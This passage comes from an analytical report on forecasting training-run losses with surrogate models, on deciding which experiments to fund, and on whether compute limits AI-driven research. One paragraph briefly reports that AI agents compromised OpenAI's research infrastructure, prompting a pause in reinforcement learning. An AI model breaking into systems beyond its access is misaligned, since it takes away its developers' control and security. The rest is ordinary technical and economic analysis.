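where Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. Of the three shares, 40% has the lowest predicted loss, but its result is almost certain to be close to 3.01, which is no improvement. The developer should try 70% next, because its loss could plausibly be well below 3.00. After that trial, the developer updates the predictions and chooses again.

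Trials often use different amounts of compute, so a developer can choose the one with the highest expected improvement per unit of compute. A trial with an expected improvement of only 0.002 would be better than the 70% trial if it used a tenth as much compute.

In the last row of the table, at 100% code and far from all three trials, the prediction has almost returned to the starting assumption of 3.10, although the loss had fallen with every increase in code. This weakness also appears when the input is model size. A plain Gaussian process fitted to small models doesn't continue their trend to a much larger model, so developers have to build a trend into it or use a separate formula for the final extrapolation.

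### Imbue's 70-billion-parameter model

*Open-sourcing CARBS* describes how the AI company Imbue used a Gaussian process to plan a language model with 70 billion parameters. Imbue's search algorithm, CARBS, looks for the best configuration at every level of training compute instead of a single best one overall. Lines through these configurations show how each setting should change as runs get larger.

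Imbue ran two searches with models of roughly 300 million to 3 billion parameters. The first used more than 1,400 runs to tune 21 settings, including the weights of 11 datasets and three filters for web text. The second used more than 400 runs to tune seven settings, including model size, learning rate and batch size. Imbue then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, and finally the 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, which took 100 times as much compute.

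Imbue predicted the large model's loss on the answers to multiple-choice questions after fine-tuning. For the final jump in scale, it used a simple curve through the 7-billion-parameter run and the best small runs, rather than the Gaussian process. Imbue reports that the prediction was accurate, but it gives no numerical error or uncertainty range and doesn't compare the forecast with any other method.

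The search was less reliable for judging individual settings. A filter that removed web pages according to their perplexity seemed very helpful in the small runs but showed no benefit in later tests at larger scale. Imbue suspects a spurious correlation, which is a risk when a search varies 21 settings at once. The Gaussian process did help explain why a group of larger runs had failed, pointing to the width of the networks instead of the learning rate.

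The finished model did about as well as Llama 2 70B on most of Imbue's tests but worse overall. Imbue didn't train a second large model with settings chosen another way, so this comparison doesn't show whether the search helped.

### Searching for a data mixture at several model sizes

*Data Mixture Optimization* (Yen, Siah and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to the proportions of five text sources. It uses a multi-fidelity search, which can choose small, less informative trials as well as large ones. For each trial, the algorithm picks the combination of data mixture, model size and number of training steps with the highest expected improvement per unit of compute. Its Gaussian process includes a linear trend, so it predicts better results for larger models and longer runs.

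Training a new model for every trial would have taken too much compute, so Yen and colleagues tested the search on a simulator, a small neural network that predicted the results of training runs. They trained 472 models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters and fitted the network to 422 of them. On the other 50, its predictions explained at least 95% of the variance in every measure. Using the simulator, the search found the best mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model 2.6 times faster than a search that used only models of the target size and stopped poor runs early, and 3.3 times faster than random search.

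These speedups may not carry over to real training. The simulator always returns the same result for the same configuration, while real runs vary with the random seed. The target size was also within the range of the 472 runs, so the simulator never predicted results for a model larger than those in the runs it was fitted to.

The real runs provide firmer evidence about which experiments are informative. A network fitted to half of the 1-billion-parameter runs explained 68% of the variance in the other half's loss on scientific papers. Adding the 700-million-parameter runs raised this to 92%, but adding all the smaller sizes as well raised it only to 93%. The smaller models also added almost nothing more on other measures. In another experiment, 32 runs stopped before the halfway point predicted final losses better than 16 complete runs that used the same compute, explaining 82% of the variance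 compared with 69%.

### A neural law for the full configuration

In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026) fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to predict a training run's final loss from its full configuration, including the architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and batch size. The data came from two public projects, Marin and StepLaw. Marin's runs differ in optimizer and many other settings, while StepLaw's differ only in model size, dataset size, learning rate and batch size.

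Zhang, Wen and Ma first fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to the best run at each combination of model size and number of training tokens. They then trained the surrogate network to predict how far each run's loss would be from the formula's prediction. The training set had 3,225 runs with models of up to 430 million parameters. The test set had 796 other runs in that range and 1,109 runs with larger models, of up to 1.2 billion parameters, which took up to ten times as much compute as any run in the training set. The table gives the average error in the predicted loss.

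| Predictor | Marin, up to 430 million | Marin, larger | StepLaw, up to 430 million | StepLaw, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.057 | 0.024 | 0.070 | 0.044 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.019 | 0.033 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Network and formula | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| Network alone | 0.013 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.099 |

For models within the training range, the formula alone had errors five to seven times as large as those of the network with the formula. For larger models, its errors were only 1.4 times as large on the Marin runs and twice as large on the StepLaw runs. Removing the formula from the network barely changed the Marin errors within the training range but made them nine times as large outside it. The network had therefore learned how settings affect the loss, while the formula supplied most of the extrapolation to larger models.

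The formula alone is an easy baseline to beat, because it describes well-tuned runs and was used here to predict many badly tuned ones. Choosing the learning rate and batch size for a larger model is a harder test. Zhang, Wen and Ma found that their surrogate did this about as well as existing power laws. At the largest size, 1.07 billion parameters, it overestimated the loss, partly because the underlying formula did too. The learning rates chosen with it also tended to be too high, perhaps because small models use higher ones.

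The surrogate gives a single number without an uncertainty range. It also cannot predict that a run will fail, because its training data excluded runs that diverged, were unstable, or ended with a loss more than 0.3 above the best for their size. The logs include no mixture-of-experts models and only two pretraining datasets, so a developer with a new architecture or dataset would have to train the surrogate further on runs that use it.

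### Stopping runs early when fitting a scaling law

Surrogates can also reduce the compute needed for the experiments used to fit a scaling formula. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (Schram, Hiller and colleagues, 2026) builds on successive halving, a method that trains all the models briefly, stops the least promising and divides the next share of the compute budget among the rest. Repeating this concentrates the compute on a few models. The final fit still includes the curves of the stopped models.

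Plain halving ranks the models by their current loss, which favours small ones. With little compute, a small model is ahead because it can take more training steps, but its loss levels off sooner. Schram and colleagues therefore use a Gaussian process, fitted to all the loss curves together, to predict the lowest loss each model could reach if it were trained to the end. Small models' curves that have started to flatten help predict when larger models' curves will.

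They tested this on 90 training curves of real models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Counting only the trials in which plain halving missed the best model, the lowest loss found was on average up to 2.84% better than with plain halving.

Stopping runs early gives the much larger saving of up to 98.7%, with or without a surrogate. Schram and colleagues gave 20 models a total budget of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, while training them all to the end would have taken 7.7 × 10<sup>20</sup>. Plain halving had the same budget, so it saved just as much. Schram and colleagues then compared the resulting scaling laws with two reference laws, one fitted to all 90 curves and one to the selected models after full training. Plain halving came closer to the reference in six of 12 comparisons, halving with the surrogate came closer in five, and one was a tie. Although the surrogate helped find a better model,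 it didn't make the scaling law more accurate.

Schram and colleagues report a larger benefit when the Gaussian process also extends the curves after the budget runs out. This reduced the area between the estimated and true scaling laws from 5.84 to 0.51 with the smallest budget, and from 2.17 to 0.00 with the largest. But they simulated these curves from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants. Real curves are noisier and may not follow that formula at larger scale.

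### Prediction beyond the range of past runs

A surrogate is most useful to a developer if it can predict a run larger than any in its training data. The studies tested this to very different degrees:

| Study | Largest training example | Largest test | Check of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 8.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | About 450 times the compute, with the model's other test scores known | None |
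| Zhang, Jin and colleagues | Varies by period | Later models within the same range of compute | Within 2 points of 98% on four of six tests |
| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | 1 billion parameters | 12 billion parameters, with 20% of the run known | 80% ranges contained 77.6% of results |
| Imbue | 7 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 100 times the compute, one run | None |
| Yen and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | Same size, on a simulator | None |
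| Zhang, Wen and Ma | 430 million parameters | Up to 10 times the compute | None |
| Schram and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters | Beyond the budget only on simulated curves | Gave bounds but not how often they held |

The two largest jumps, by factors of 450 and 100, are weaker evidence than they appear. For the 450-fold jump, the surrogate had the finished model's scores on similar tests, and the 100-fold jump is a single result without an error figure. Among the studies that predicted runs from their configurations alone and measured the errors on real models, the largest jump was tenfold. The biggest StepLaw run in that test, with 1.07 billion parameters and 57 billion tokens, took 3.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of the compute of a 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP run.

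The most successful extrapolations relied on a simple trend for the effect of scale. Zhang, Wen and Ma's network needed Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, and Imbue fitted a curve to its best runs. The surrogate in *Meta Models* also corrected a scaling formula, and it halved the error of Marin's forecasts for the large Delphi runs. Adding more settings to a surrogate therefore doesn't remove the uncertainty about the formula's floor and exponents, which is the largest uncertainty in forecasts far from the data.

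A stated uncertainty can also be wrong, because it depends on the surrogate's assumptions. In the example with code in the training data, the predicted loss at 70% was 3.042 with a standard deviation of 0.072. If the developer had assumed a length scale of 40 percentage points instead of 20, the same three trials would have led to a prediction of 3.001 with a standard deviation of 0.021. The three trials alone aren't enough to determine which length scale is right, and the choice affects predictions most at percentages far from those tested.

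Testing whether the ranges are reliable requires results the surrogate has not seen. In such a test, 77.6% of results fell within NeuNeu's ranges, close to the intended 80%. But that figure combines small and large models, and familiar and new recipes, so it could look right even if the ranges were too wide for familiar runs and too narrow for the largest. A developer planning a larger run would need the same figure for the largest held-out models alone.

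## Deciding which large experiments to run

A forecast is worth paying for only if it could change what the developer does. Its value depends on its cost, how often it is right and how much is at stake. Decision theorists call this the value of information, the average improvement in the outcome from deciding with the forecast instead of without it.

### The value of a test

Suppose a developer is considering a new recipe for the next large run, and let one unit be 1% of the cost of that run. Compared with the current recipe, the new one gains 20 units with probability 0.7 and loses 30 with probability 0.3. Adopting it untested is worth, on average,

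0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5.

With a perfect test, the developer would adopt the recipe only if it helped, for an expected value of 0.7 × 20 = 14. If the test costs 5, the net value is 9, so the developer should run it.

Now suppose that the test is right only 80% of the time, for good and bad recipes alike. A good recipe passes with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and a bad one slips through with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Following the test is then worth

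0.56 × 20 − 0.06 × 30 = 9.4

before its cost and 4.4 after. That is less than 5, so the developer should adopt the recipe untested, even though the test would catch four out of five bad recipes.

The margin is only 0.6 units, and small changes to the example reverse the answer:

| Change to the example | Adopt untested | Test first, after cost | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4.4 | Adopt untested |
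| Test costs 4 instead of 5 | 5 | 5.4 | Test |
| Test is right 85% of the time | 5 | 5.6 | Test |
| Gain and loss both double | 10 | 13.8 | Test |
| A bad recipe loses 40 instead of 30 | 2 | 3.8 | Test |
| Probability of a gain is 0.6 | 0 | 2.2 | Test |
| Probability of a gain is 0.4 | −10 | −2.2 | Keep the current recipe |

If the test is right with probability q, running it and acting on the result is worth 23q − 9 before the cost of the test. At a cost of 5, the test has to be right at least 83% of the time to be worth running. Below 61% it is worthless even if it is free, because the new recipe would still be the better bet after an unfavourable result. The developer's initial estimate of the probability of a gain matters as much as the test's accuracy. With 80% accuracy and a cost of 5, testing is worthwhile only if that probability is between 50% and 68%. Above that range the developer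 should go ahead without testing, and below it the developer should drop the idea.

Proxy runs often use little enough compute to be worth running. In DataDecide, small runs that took about 2% of the large run's compute ordered about 80% of pairs correctly. One such run for each recipe would take 4 units, which makes the test just worth running. A difference of 20 or 30 units should be easier to detect than most differences in DataDecide, but a leading developer would also be extrapolating much further.

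A second, independent test with the same accuracy would add only 0.8 units, because it would seldom change the decision. It would add nothing if it shared the first test's flaw, such as using models too small to show how the recipe behaves at scale. After one small test, a larger test is therefore usually a better use of compute than a repeat.

### From a hundred ideas to one large run

Developers have far more ideas than they can test at large scale. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, said on a podcast quoted by Transformer that a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to a large run. A sensible approach is to test many ideas in the smallest runs and promote only a few to larger ones.

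Suppose 10 of 100 ideas would improve the large model, the first test is right 80% of the time, and the second, on a larger rung, is right 90% of the time. The table gives compute as a share of the large run's, assuming the developer already has results for the current recipe.

| Stage | Runs | Compute per run | Total | Ideas left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 26, of which 8 are good |
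| Larger rung | 26 | 0.2% | 5.2% | 9, of which 7 are good |
| Combination | 10 | 0.5% | 5% | One combined recipe |
| Intermediate check | 1 | 5% | 5% | One combined recipe |

The whole procedure takes 16% of the large run's compute and loses about three of the ten good ideas. Testing all 100 ideas at the intermediate scale would take five times the compute of the large run.

The bar for promoting an idea to the next test should depend on how much compute that test uses. Suppose a good idea saves 2% of the large run's compute and the next test uses about 0.2%. An idea that passes the first test has a 31% chance of being good, so its expected saving is about 0.6%, three times what the next test uses. An idea that fails still has a 2.7% chance of being good, but its expected saving is only about 0.05%, so the developer should drop it. If the next test used only 0.02%, even the ideas that failed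 would be worth testing again. A low bar therefore makes sense early on, when the next test uses little compute compared with the saving that would be lost by dropping a good idea.

The ideas that pass screening will look better than they are, because some passed partly by luck. The developer should therefore estimate their gains again using only the new runs, with new random seeds. Gains can grow or shrink with scale, so it may be worth running another rung for an idea that trails on the first but is catching up, and dropping one whose lead is fading.

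Nine surviving changes can form 512 recipes, too many to test. The combination stage uses ten runs, one with all nine changes and nine that each leave one out. If leaving out a change doesn't hurt performance, the developer can remove it. Some changes will probably fail this test, because improvements overlap, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

The intermediate run tests the forecast as well as the recipe. Before it starts, the developer predicts its loss from the smaller runs. If the prediction misses, the developer has reason to look for the cause before starting a run that uses 20 times as much compute. If it holds, the developer can add the new result to the fit and needs to extrapolate only 20-fold to the final run.

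### A forecast and a stopping rule for the large run

Before the large run, the developer should record the loss expected at several points during training and decide how large a deviation will trigger an investigation. The developer should set this limit in advance because people who have already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a run will find reasons to continue it. The limit should reflect the size of earlier forecasts' errors on runs left out of the fit. It also has to be tight because, by Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a model of Chinchilla's size whose loss is 1% too high is no better than a well-run model trained with half the compute.

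A deviation doesn't always justify starting again. Suppose a run costs 100 and should produce a model worth 120, but a flaw in the recipe will reduce that to 90. If the developer notices after spending 20, finishing the run yields 90 − 80 = 10 more than abandoning it, while restarting with the flaw corrected yields 120 − 100 = 20, so the developer should restart. After spending 40, finishing yields 30 and restarting still yields 20, so the developer should continue. In general, restarting is better than continuing only while the expected shortfall, here 30, is larger than the amount already spent. The delay and the chance that the correction won't work weaken the case for restarting. If the problem is a temporary fault instead of a bad recipe, the developer can go back to a saved copy from before the fault and lose much less.

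Developers may also stop runs for safety reasons. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused for two weeks its reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment, after AI agents compromised its research infrastructure in July. In August, OpenAI further restricted work on its Astra models because preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, it allocated 59% fewer chips to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Stopping a run therefore costs less than the rental price of its chips suggests, as long as the developer has other experiments ready.

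### Questions that only a large run can settle

Some failures appear only after a model has trained for a long time. The first reinforcement-learning recipe that Khatri and colleagues tried would have passed a 1,000 GPU-hour test but broke down later. A developer can look for these failures by training a small model for an unusually long time. But instability that depends on network size, or on connecting very many chips, may not appear until the full run.

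Interactions between changes are also hard to rule out. The combination stage measures them at one scale, but two changes that work well together in a small model may interfere in a large one. If the intermediate and large runs both use the full combination, the developer would need further runs to find out which change caused a problem in the large run. This is a reason to leave out changes with small or doubtful benefits.

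New abilities are the hardest to anticipate, as Bhagia and colleagues' experiments showed when performance jumped suddenly on multiple-choice questions answered by letter. During a large run, a developer can test each saved copy of the model for known abilities, but not for abilities that nobody has a test for. A large run is therefore partly an experiment, and some of its value lies in what the developer learns for the next one.

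### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The estimate is based on press reports that OpenAI's accounts showed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it put actual research spending in 2024 at $2 billion. The final runs' share of the total would fall from about 10% to 8% if the cost was spread over three years, and rise to 12% if it wasn't spread at all.

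Most of the uncertainty about the cost of the final runs comes from GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run and the price per chip-hour imply that it cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Even the top figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion, so it is fairly safe to conclude that final runs took a minority of the money. The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, and they include projections for the last quarter of that year.

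OpenAI used roughly nine times as much compute on everything else as on its final runs. Epoch AI attributes most of that other compute to research and experiments, but nobody outside the company knows how much went to testing recipes for a planned run. The hundred-idea procedure above takes 16% as much compute as the large run. Repeated rounds of testing and research for later models probably explain part of the difference.

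A company that copies proven methods should need fewer experiments, because each idea is more likely to work. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in two smaller Chinese companies. MiniMax fits the prediction. It spent $141 million on research and development compute, and the share that went to final training runs was more than twice OpenAI's. Z.ai spent $216 million, and its share was close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's higher share also depends on its Hailuo video models. Without their final runs, the share drops to 12.2%, though this is a lower bound because the total still includes Hailuo's research costs. Three companies are too few to show whether companies that copy proven methods experiment less.

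More recent figures are for Anthropic, which doesn't disclose how its spending divides between experiments and final runs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use of its Claude models. The figure for the first half of 2025 was at least $1.2 billion. These totals also include computation that neither trains nor tests a model, and the amount is growing as Anthropic's staff use more AI agents.

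### Large runs that disappointed

Records of failed large runs would be the best evidence of how well developers choose which large runs to do, but companies publish little about their failures. xAI's Grok 4 may be one such failure. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had found through experiments. Andrew Lohn, whose forecast of slowing compute growth appears above, said that xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result".

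Grok 4's performance is public, but that explanation is a guess, because xAI has not said how many experiments it ran beforehand or what loss it expected. The size of the run is also uncertain, and about half of its compute may have gone to reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that the pretraining in particular went badly.

Even less is public about Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. Meta previewed the model in April 2025, while it was still training, and then postponed its release. Press reports said engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Without the final loss and the forecasts from Meta's smaller runs, outsiders can't tell whether the forecasts were wrong, something broke during training, or the model performed as expected but competitors had moved ahead.

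A large run can perform as forecast and still be the wrong choice. GPT-4.5 scored about as well as its compute would predict, but OpenAI then found that post-training a smaller model was a better use of compute. In the value-of-information example, the new recipe was compared with the current recipe, which was worth 0. For a real run, the developer has to compare the expected gain with the gain from the best other use of the same chips, which could be more experiments.

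### Whether AI researchers would still need large experiments

AI systems do a growing share of AI research, and it is unclear whether they could keep making progress without more compute for experiments. If they can design better small experiments and learn more from the results, additional AI labour could partly replace compute. But if every important idea eventually needs a test near the scale of the largest models, the number of such tests a company can afford will limit progress.

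Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure which is closer to the truth. Their model combines research compute K and labour L into an effective research effort:

F = (γK<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − γ)L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>.

The constant γ sets the weight of compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. With equal weights and fixed compute, ten times as much labour raises F 4.6-fold if σ is 2.58 but only 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5. If σ is close to 0, the same increase in labour barely raises F.

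They then asked when AI systems doing AI research could cause explosive growth with a fixed stock of chips. If σ is below 1, this happens only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider implausible. If σ is above 1, explosive growth looks possible as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu examined how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. They had 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The result was 2.58, so compute and labour looked like good substitutes. They then replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run,

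E = x × (research compute / training compute),

where x measures how much the company gains by extrapolating from small runs. If runs with a thousandth of the frontier's compute are informative enough, x is 1,000. In this version σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would make labour useless without more experiments.

We can't tell from the data which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of each company's training compute. The ratio in E is then the same for every company and year. The second estimate of σ therefore depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices and training compute, not on how many experiments anyone ran. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The first estimate lacks the same data but is less sensitive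 to the problem.

Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, but the disagreement is largely about whether AI systems could raise it. If a company's research compute grows fourfold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's total capacity, and the largest run grows fivefold, then x has to rise by 25% a year to keep E constant, for example from 1,000 to 1,250. The company would then have to learn as much from a run with 1/1,250 of the frontier's compute as it did from one with 1/1,000, which seems a modest requirement.

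The value of x also depends on what researchers want to learn. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from runs with at most 1/10,000 of its compute, so x can be in the thousands for loss. Bhagia and colleagues could predict scores on multiple-choice questions answered by letter only after a quarter to a half of the target run, which makes x between 2 and 4. AI researchers could probably make rapid progress on ideas that lower loss predictably, but might still need large runs to discover interactions and new abilities.

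Recent economic models do not settle whether a shortage of compute will slow AI progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for experiments and compute for training among several possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies when AI labour can replace human labour and explicitly leaves out both compute bottlenecks.

Internal company evidence shows that agents now do much of the work of running experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Part of this rise may come from researchers delegating different tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them.

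Agents contribute less to deciding which experiments should get compute. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that they still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of the researchers described working out ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

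OpenAI's September report calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot, so the record doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

The strongest evidence against a compute bottleneck comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems and had extensive access to Anthropic's internal data. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its main findings. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also saw no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent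 further progress in the next 12 months.

METR isn't confident in this last finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Outsiders can't check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

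*Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports that sceptics have replied that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's finding about training compute only partly answers them, since a company can also use additional chips for experiments. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold in a year. The absence of a bottleneck while compute was growing that fast is weak evidence of what would happen if compute stopped growing, which is the case Whitfill and Wu model.

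A better test would give some research teams more agents while holding their compute fixed. OpenAI has so far only asked its researchers about a similar trade. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median answer was 40% of the team's staff. If compute were the scarce input and labour couldn't replace any of it, researchers would have no reason to give up compute for agents. But the answers are hypothetical, and a team could manage with fewer experiments more easily for three months than for several years.
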